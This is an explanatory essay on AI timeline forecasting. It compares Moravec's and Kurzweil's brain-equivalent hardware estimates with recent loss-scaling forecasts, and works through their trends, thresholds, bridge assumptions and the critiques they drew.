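# Loss scaling forecasts and the hardware-parity forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

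## What does a date for human-level AI have to assume?

Researchers have tried for decades to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level, meaning that machines match people across the range of human abilities. In the 1990s and 2000s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolated computer prices to find when a cheap machine could perform as much. Since 2020 a second group of forecasts has been based on language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. These forecasts start from a model's measured prediction error, called the loss, which falls in a regular way as developers use more computation for training. Brain-equivalent computation and loss are very different quantities, but a date derived from either depends on the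 same kinds of assumption.

### Trend, threshold and bridge

The trend is how fast a measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, changes. The threshold is the value of that quantity at which the forecaster expects the capability to be within reach. The bridge assumption is the claim that reaching the threshold brings the capability immediately or soon after.

Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, makes all three assumptions. He observed that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months. His threshold was a machine costing about $1,000 with the speed of a human brain, which he put at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), and he expected such machines in the 2020s. Such a machine has hardware parity, meaning that for a stated price it performs as many operations per second as the forecaster thinks the brain needs. His bridge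 from hardware to AI was the claim that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which AI researchers get faster computers.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the assumption that faster hardware would lead to human-level AI. He wrote that progress had followed machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought processing power was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and a faster machine might not help with those. Moravec answered that computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances, though he granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. A reader could accept Moravec's estimate that matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS,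 and his forecast of such hardware in the 2020s, and still agree with Hanson that hardware might not be enough.

The loss-based forecasts divide in the same way. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimated how much training a model would need before an expert would require a very long sample to tell its writing from a human's. They get this threshold by extending a fitted loss curve over many more orders of magnitude of computation than the original measurements covered. The curve contains no dates, so the trend has to come from the growth of computing budgets and from improvements in chips and algorithms. Their bridge, which they state explicitly, is that a model whose output is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. They point out that the converse fails, since a program can play Go superbly without playing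 like a human. They therefore treat their threshold as an upper bound.

### Speed, training compute and loss

Moravec measures computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By his account, a low-end $1,000 personal computer ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, objected that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design, and concluded that estimates in MIPS would probably be good only to an order of magnitude.

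Most recent forecasts count in FLOP instead. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model, whereas FLOP per second is a speed, like MIPS. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP per second, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

A computer fast enough to run a program may be far too slow to train it in a practical amount of time. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) uses 10^16 calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If one calculation counts as one FLOP, a single machine at Kurzweil's brain speed would need roughly 1,600 years to do that training. Moravec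 anticipated some of this. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's processor, which would do the learning once and pass the results to many cheap machines. A factory computer that much faster than Kurzweil's figure would cut the 1,600 years to about 19 months. Moravec's forecast for the 2020s, however, refers to the cheap machines.

Better algorithms also complicate the count, because they achieve the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns Barnett and Besiroglu's method into a forecast of dates, defines effective compute as the number of FLOP that a given level of performance would have required without algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the number of operations needed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

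A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the cup", and the model gave "cup", a single token, a probability of 1/4. Its loss on that token is −ln(1/4), or 1.39 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 1/2 would have given a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 a loss of zero. The model's overall loss is the average of these values over a long stretch of text, in nats per token.

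A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, the amount of data it learns from and the compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula by training many models of different sizes, and can then use it to predict the loss of a larger model before anyone builds it. But nobody can tell from a loss in nats alone whether a model can draft a contract or plan an experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that forecasters need some way of interpreting a predicted loss before they can translate it into a level of performance.

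### What the date is a date for

Forecasters also differ in what they are trying to date. Human-level AI is defined by abilities, and the list can be long. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil includes musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world and responding appropriately to emotion.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of it in 2020, described it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as a program or set of programs with that much impact. It is not obvious what would count as a comparable effect. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra quantified it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Growth had gone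 from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it.

A machine could be human-level or transformative without being both. Moravec thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial person when millions of real ones were available for far less. Such a machine might be human-level and change very little, which is why he tied his date to a price of $1,000. Conversely, Epoch AI gives scientific research as an example of a task that would be transformative if automated cheaply, and a system could conceivably do research well without being able to walk.

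Having hardware that could support either kind of AI is different from having the AI itself. Moravec's title and abstract give a date for computers, and Kurzweil calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) treats the brain's processing power, the arrival of comparable hardware and the creation of the software as separate topics.

### The waiting time

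A trend and a threshold yield a date by a short calculation. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, then after t years it equals its present value times that factor to the power t. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

years to wait = log(threshold / present value) / log(yearly growth factor)

The logarithms can be in any base, as long as both use the same one. If the threshold is 100,000 times the present value and growth is fourfold each year, the wait is log(100,000) / log(4), which in base 10 is 5 / 0.602, or 8.3 years. If the forecaster was too optimistic and the threshold should be 100 times higher, the gap becomes 10 million and the wait 11.6 years, which is 3.3 years longer.

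Sandberg counted signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex and estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, using the higher estimate delays the date by 6.6 years. Kurzweil used the same reasoning when he said that brain estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by a relatively small number of years.

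How small depends on the growth rate. The table applies the formula to several rates, two of them from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Yearly growth factor | What grows at this rate | Years to close a gap of 100,000 | Extra years if the threshold is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 28.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 | Computer performance in the late 1990s (Moravec) | 16.6 | 6.6 |
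| 4 | Worked example above | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | 2.9 |

Hardware-parity forecasts hold the price of the machine fixed, so the machine can match the brain only as computation gets cheaper. Training compute has grown much faster than chip performance per dollar because developers have also spent more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Multiplied by a yearly gain of 1.49 in performance per dollar, that makes compute grow by a factor of a little over 5. Spending growth has limits, and Epoch AI's interactive model caps the cost of a training run at a share of gross world product. Developers have also made their runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. The paper estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense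 and that developers will reach that length around 2027.

The formula assumes a constant growth factor, but a slowdown can delay the forecast date as much as an error in the threshold can. If growth is fourfold a year for five years and twofold a year after that, the wait lengthens from 8.3 years to 11.6, as it did with the hundredfold error.

Some thresholds are also uncertain by much more than a factor of 100. One participant in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* estimated that transformative AI would require about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. At fourfold annual growth, one standard deviation moves the date by about five years either way. Cotra's 2020 forecast combined several comparisons with biology, and Barnett and Besiroglu note that its compute requirements span more than 20 orders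 of magnitude, or more than 33 years of growth at the same rate.

An error in the bridge assumption does not show up in the formula. Moravec showed this, perhaps unintentionally, with a small model he offered in reply to Hanson. The model assumes that a standard research computer runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, that full human performance requires 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one such computer each then get human-level AI in year 20. If seven-eighths of them are dismissed and the savings are spent on faster machines for the rest, the date moves up to year 17, "if the remaining 125 researchers can pull the accelerated load". Nothing in the model determines whether they can. Hanson replied that to complete the model, Moravec would have to specify how many steps of trial and error the work requires, what each step costs, and how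 the number of trials varies with the number of researchers.

Epoch AI's interactive model runs many simulations and, in each one, counts transformative AI as having arrived once effective compute exceeds the requirement. The resulting probabilities therefore assume that meeting the compute requirement is enough to produce transformative AI. Someone who gave that assumption a 50% chance of being true, and saw no other route to transformative AI, would have to halve every probability.

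Some forecasters seem to discount such results heavily. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes predictions of algorithmic progress and investment from participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and enters them in Epoch AI's model. The output implied transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the participants had put the probability of that below 20%. Since they supplied the growth rates for algorithms and investment themselves, they must disagree with another part of the model, most likely the threshold or the bridge.

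## How did Moravec get from the retina to the 2020s?

Moravec began comparing brains with computers in the early 1970s, while a research student at Stanford working on computer vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he described his task as writing a program that could steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture on a PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. He often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped, and he could not reasonably try ideas that would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

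### The millionfold gap of 1976

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that a PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He reached that figure in two ways, one based on vision and one on the number of neurons.

The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Moravec noted that the visual part of the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting an edge. He therefore estimated that the visual system performs a thousand operations on each of a million points ten times a second, or 10 billion operations per second. A PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point picture, a rate of 6,250 operations per second. This made the visual system 1.6 million times faster, but he cut the ratio to about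 100,000 because a program might not need to apply every operation at every point.

His other method counted how often neurons could change state, regardless of what they were doing. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits of change per second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than about 10 million bits per second. The ratio is about four million rather than one million, but he was working in orders of magnitude.

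The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years, then the usual tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. After the combined thousandfold improvement, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million of these computers, which would put human equivalence within reach in 1986.

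Moravec used an analogy with flight to argue that more powerful hardware would lead to intelligence. Early aircraft builders struggled because their engines were too heavy for the power they produced. Once engines improved, builders could fly crude machines and refine them afterwards. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He also claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

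John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers might be enough if programmed well. He called the claim about brute-force solutions simply false and proposed a way to check it. If Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it, because on his own figures a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would finish in under nine hours.

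This is a good test, because a slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer eventually. Moravec had no such program, so McCarthy was right that ideas were missing as well as speed. But the test doesn't address Moravec's other argument, that researchers with faster machines can compare more ideas by experiment and so find the right program sooner. A researcher who has to wait two days for each trial can't run many. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

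The hardware did not arrive by 1986. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec put the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the later 1980s, at about a billion computations per second, roughly a thousandth of what a million PDP-10s would have provided. By his later account, $1,000 bought only about 1 MIPS in 1990, about what he had credited to a $1,000 machine in 1976. The 1976 price was for a bare processor and memory bought in bulk, which explains some of the discrepancy.

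### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) made a new estimate from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. Scientists understood its function unusually well, and programmers had already written robot-vision software that did similar work, so he could compare the retina directly with the software.

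The 1998 version of the calculation starts with the roughly 100 computer instructions that a vision program needs to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections per image and processes about ten images per second:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is by his estimate about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

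1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS

This is the same as 100 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec derived the retina figure by comparing what the tissue achieves with what a program achieves, so it does not require a theory of how neurons compute. Paul Hughes, commenting on the 1998 paper, suggested that structures inside each neuron might also process information, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that any such contribution was already present in the retina's output, unless the retina was producing results nobody had yet suspected.

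Extending the figure to the rest of the brain is more doubtful. Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons in 1988 and got 10 trillion operations per second, but when he scaled up by volume in 1998, he got 100 trillion. The volume ratio was also rough. He described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. His factor of 100,000 implies a retina of 0.015 cubic centimeters.

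Sandberg objected that the retina is a specialized, nearly flat structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. He also preferred to scale by neuron count. Because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, he concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make his total 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg's separate estimate from signals in the cortex, 10 billion MIPS, is higher than Moravec's.

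Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favor the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells it takes. He admitted that the retina might be unrepresentative in either direction. Its tissue may be unusually efficient because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, in which case he had overestimated the brain's computing power. He had underestimated it if the retina's need for transparency ruled out better designs. Although his own first estimate, in 1974, had counted switching events, he later rejected the count of signals in the cortex because the same number of switching events can yield very different amounts of useful computation.

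The threshold also depends on very efficient software. A computer running at 100 million MIPS could spend 1,000 instructions per second on each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec said this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for detecting edges but not for language or planning.

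Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as in ordinary computers. The check is weak, since he assumed the one-byte figure, and computers have that ratio because buyers want machines that respond at a human pace.

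### The price trend and the $1,000 machine

Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, using data for 150 machines. Between 1940 and 1980 the amount grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. The doubling time shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s.

Moravec (1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*) wrote that personal computers provided a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. That would happen by about 2017 with one doubling a year, 2027 with one every 18 months, and 2037 with one every two years. The 1997 computers cost a few thousand dollars, so reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 would take another doubling or two. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for progress somewhat slower than in the late 1990s, but not as slow as in the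 1950s.

Moravec trusted the trend partly because an earlier warning of its end had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometers, experienced engineers warned that miniaturization would soon end, but progress then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometers. Moravec thought manufacturers could keep improving existing techniques for another decade, after which devices that exploit quantum effects might take over.

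Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to exceed it within ten years. David Villa, another commenter, thought $20 million would be well spent just to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that a little more money might produce machines able to improve on themselves. Moravec answered that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and too few people believed it would pay off.

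This judgment affects the date much more than the dispute over neurons and volume does. Going from a $20 million machine to a $1,000 one requires 20,000 times as much computing per dollar, which takes 14 years at one doubling a year. A tenfold change in the brain estimate shifts the date by only 3.3 years at the same rate.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) wrote that in 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected one, but thought an effort like the nuclear weapons laboratories' could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to calculate when enough computing power would become cheap.

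| Year of estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (recalled in 2004) | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| 1976 | About 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | 2030 |
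| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

In 2004 he remembered the forecast from the 1980s slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

Between 1976 and 1988, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, while the computer price he assumed fell from $1 million to $1,000. The lower price accounts for much more of the forecast's move from 1986 to 2030 than the higher brain estimate does. Between 1988 and 1998, the brain estimate rose tenfold again, but the forecast date barely changed because computers had become cheaper faster than he expected.

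### Did computing power set the pace of AI?

None of this establishes that AI would follow the hardware. Moravec based that claim on the history of AI programs, beginning with what robots could see at different computing speeds.

| Computing speed | Vision task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex gray patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Following a road |
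| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Moravec inferred the 10,000 MIPS entry from programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS. A machine a thousand times faster would need a few seconds. He saw a similar progression in reading printed text. Programs on 10 MIPS computers used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters, and once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

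These were real data on ability against computing power. They show that, with the programs of the time, some tasks were out of reach below a certain speed, but not that speed was enough. Programs, training data and researchers' experience had improved along with the computers, and Moravec did not separate their effects, which he could have done by, for example, running old programs on new machines. The data also stop at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and every task in the table is visual.

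His second piece of evidence was that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. Research groups multiplied and budgets shrank, so scientists who had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period, computers began to recognize speech well and to drive vehicles across country. If computing power was the limit, that would explain the disappointing progress of the earlier decades.

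Hanson asked which computers mattered for AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's machine, the field could advance faster by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the fastest machine that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that this machine's power had not grown either, and Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990. Moravec had tried one in 1992. His robot program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS on it because the processors communicated slowly, while his desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. He had tested only one program, though he said that other users had found the same.

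Moravec then built a toy model that shows how strongly he held the assumption. In it, a thousand researchers get human-level AI in year 20. He stipulated that they cannot succeed until their standard computer reaches 100 million MIPS, so the model could not have produced AI on weaker hardware, whatever they discovered. In the most extreme version, only ten researchers remain, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, and the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, so even in his own model, having sufficient hardware no longer fixed the date of AI. He did think the amount of trial and error needed was finite, because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments and engineers had already repeated much of that work.

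Hanson also objected that AI had progressed with computer speed only in fields that researchers already considered limited by speed. Moravec replied that the researchers were wrong about the other fields. He said that McCarthy and others had tried to reproduce conscious reasoning, whereas most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he expected a commercial robot industry to supply the experiments and data.

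A better answer to Hanson might have been EQP, a program Moravec used as an example in his own paper. In 1996, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, it proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS it would have needed nearly five years. Computing power plainly helped with this abstract reasoning, but a single proof cannot show that it also helped with common sense or language.

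Moravec's longest record of how ability grew with computing power came from chess. Chess had escaped the stall because IBM and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, programs went from very poor play to world-champion level as the number of move sequences they could examine increased ten-million-fold. Moravec acknowledged that a few good ideas and large collections of stored positions also helped.

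Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer. That is about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the retina calculation.

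Deep Blue's result against Kasparov gives only slight support to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because he had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Deep Blue had equalled Kasparov with 1/1,000 of the estimated power, or with 1/3, Moravec could have chosen that fraction as the efficiency instead. The result would have counted against his estimate only if Deep Blue had needed more computing power than he attributed to the entire brain.

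Chess may also have been an unusually easy case. Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, pointed out that a chess program has a relatively simple structure, that Go is harder and that everyday thinking is harder still. He said that little had come of Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose organizers had emphasized how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. He thought a machine needed the right organization as well as speed. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence with a brain about a thousandth the size of a human's, while AI researchers' computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. His reply helps explain why AI had disappointed, but it leaves open how much a machine would need besides speed.

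### What did he predict for 2010?

Several writers have since disagreed about whether Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) read *Mind Children* as making that forecast. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues against using estimates of the brain to predict when AI will arrive, opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec announcing that strong AI will arrive around 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others objected that *Mind Children* does not say this.

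The book supports Christiano. Moravec expected that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The heading of that discussion puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. The book's first sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, says that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

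Moravec thought that progress depended on the machines AI researchers could actually use, and he did not expect them to get the largest ones. He still held this view in 1998, when he expected supercomputers to pass his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2008 but told Duch that he hoped to see robots with the perception and movement of a lizard by 2010. A reader might still arrive at 2010 for human equivalence by assuming that computing power is what limits AI and that the first computer with enough of it settles the date. The forecast that did tie human equivalence to an early, expensive machine was the one for 1986.

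Moravec's dates for AI itself varied much more than his dates for cheap hardware. In his reply to Villa, he said he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". In the 1998 paper, he suggested that machines would match people in their strongest abilities, such as social interaction, within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers running at 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after he thought such a computer would cost $1,000.

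## How did Kurzweil get 2029, and what did he say about software?

Kurzweil allowed only about six years between cheap hardware and human-level AI, much less than Moravec did. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023 and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people. The computer passes if the judges can't reliably tell it from the people.

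Kurzweil published the 2029 date before he made the 2005 calculation that supports it. In an extract from his 2024 book, posted on the Live Forever Club's website, he writes that he has predicted 2029 consistently since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

### The hardware calculation

Kurzweil made two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower one, 10^16 calculations per second, is for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying its cells. It is 100 times Moravec's 1998 figure. The higher estimate is for simulating every neuron and every connection:

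10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

Kurzweil used the lower figure for his forecast. The approach behind that figure needs a thousand times less hardware but more knowledge, because a programmer has to find out what a brain region does before reproducing it.

To explain why computing gets cheaper, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts from two equations. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

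V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Greater knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. Computing power is proportional to W, so it also grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil's data did not show a fixed doubling time. When Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, he found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He therefore added the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both computing power and resources:

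dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The exponent itself grows exponentially, which is why he called the growth double exponential. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines has this form, with S standing for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, and 6 × 4.5 − 11 is about 16, so $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second.

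The double exponential makes little difference to this date. If the curve's 2005 doubling time of about 13.6 months had stayed fixed from then on, $1,000 would have bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2025 instead of 2023. It matters much more for later dates. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the power of ten billion human brains, or 10^26 calculations per second, around 2049. At the fixed rate that would take until about 2063.

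The higher brain estimate, 10^19 calculations per second, delays the hardware by more. If the price of computing halves every year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years (log(1,000)/log(2)), which moves 2023 to 2033. On Kurzweil's curve the delay is about eight and a half years, because the price halves faster over time. Both dates are later than 2029, but they are for a machine that costs $1,000. On the same curve, a computer that meets the higher estimate would cost about $8,000 in 2029, and one such computer is enough to take a Turing test. If the price curve held, hardware was unlikely to be the reason the 2029 forecast was wrong.

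Kurzweil separately dated the singularity to 2045. He used the term for technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. AI Impacts, a group that researches when advanced AI might arrive, reconstructed his book's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that this date also comes largely from hardware. Kurzweil put the combined power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected industry to be building about that much new capacity every year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should wait for that billionfold increase.

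### From brain scans to software

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought that understanding how the brain organizes its resources was even more critical. He expected researchers to gain this understanding by reverse-engineering the brain, which meant scanning it, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same.

For software, Kurzweil relied on a second trend. Brain-scanning tools, he wrote, were doubling their resolution in space and time every year, and databases of scans and brain models were doubling about as fast. He also thought researchers were turning new data into working models soon after they got it. With hardware and software both growing exponentially, he expected both to be ready by the end of the 2020s.

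Including software makes Kurzweil's forecast more complete than one based on hardware parity alone, but he set no threshold for software. His hardware forecast had a starting value, a growth rate and a target of 10^16. AI Impacts objected that he argued only that software progress would be fast in some sense. He did not measure that progress in years or compare it with hardware progress, so a reader can't tell whether the software would be ready by 2029.

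One of his examples shows what such a measurement might look like. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes on a talk in which Kurzweil described a simulation of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation had just over 10,000 neurons. If researchers had doubled that number every year from 2006, they would have reached his figure of 10^11 neurons in about 23 years, or 2029. Kurzweil does not seem to have made this calculation, and it would have been weak evidence for that date, because a simulation can have as many neurons as a brain and still have the wrong connections between them, or the wrong rules for how those connections change.

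The second trend therefore needs its own bridge assumption, that enough scan data will yield an understanding of how the brain works. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves questioned this assumption in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain tissue by imaging thin slices with an electron microscope, told Nautilus magazine that there is no point at which a person can suddenly claim to understand the brain.

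On software, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. In the 2006 talk he said that the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. That is too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the genome must describe a simpler system that organizes itself as it grows and learns. He added that models of the brain often get simpler at higher levels of description.

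This is a good reason to think that researchers don't have to discover a separate design for every circuit, but it isn't a basis for estimating how long they will take to discover the brain's design. A short program can be very hard to work out from its output, and researchers can have the genome's text without being able to read the brain's design in it.

### Allen's complexity brake

Allen and Greaves agreed that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the three routes to that software they considered: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that duplicating a brain would still require knowing how its parts behave, because even a good scan leaves that out.

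Their main reason for expecting slow progress was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they observed that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and experience have refined each circuit in the brain individually. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more."

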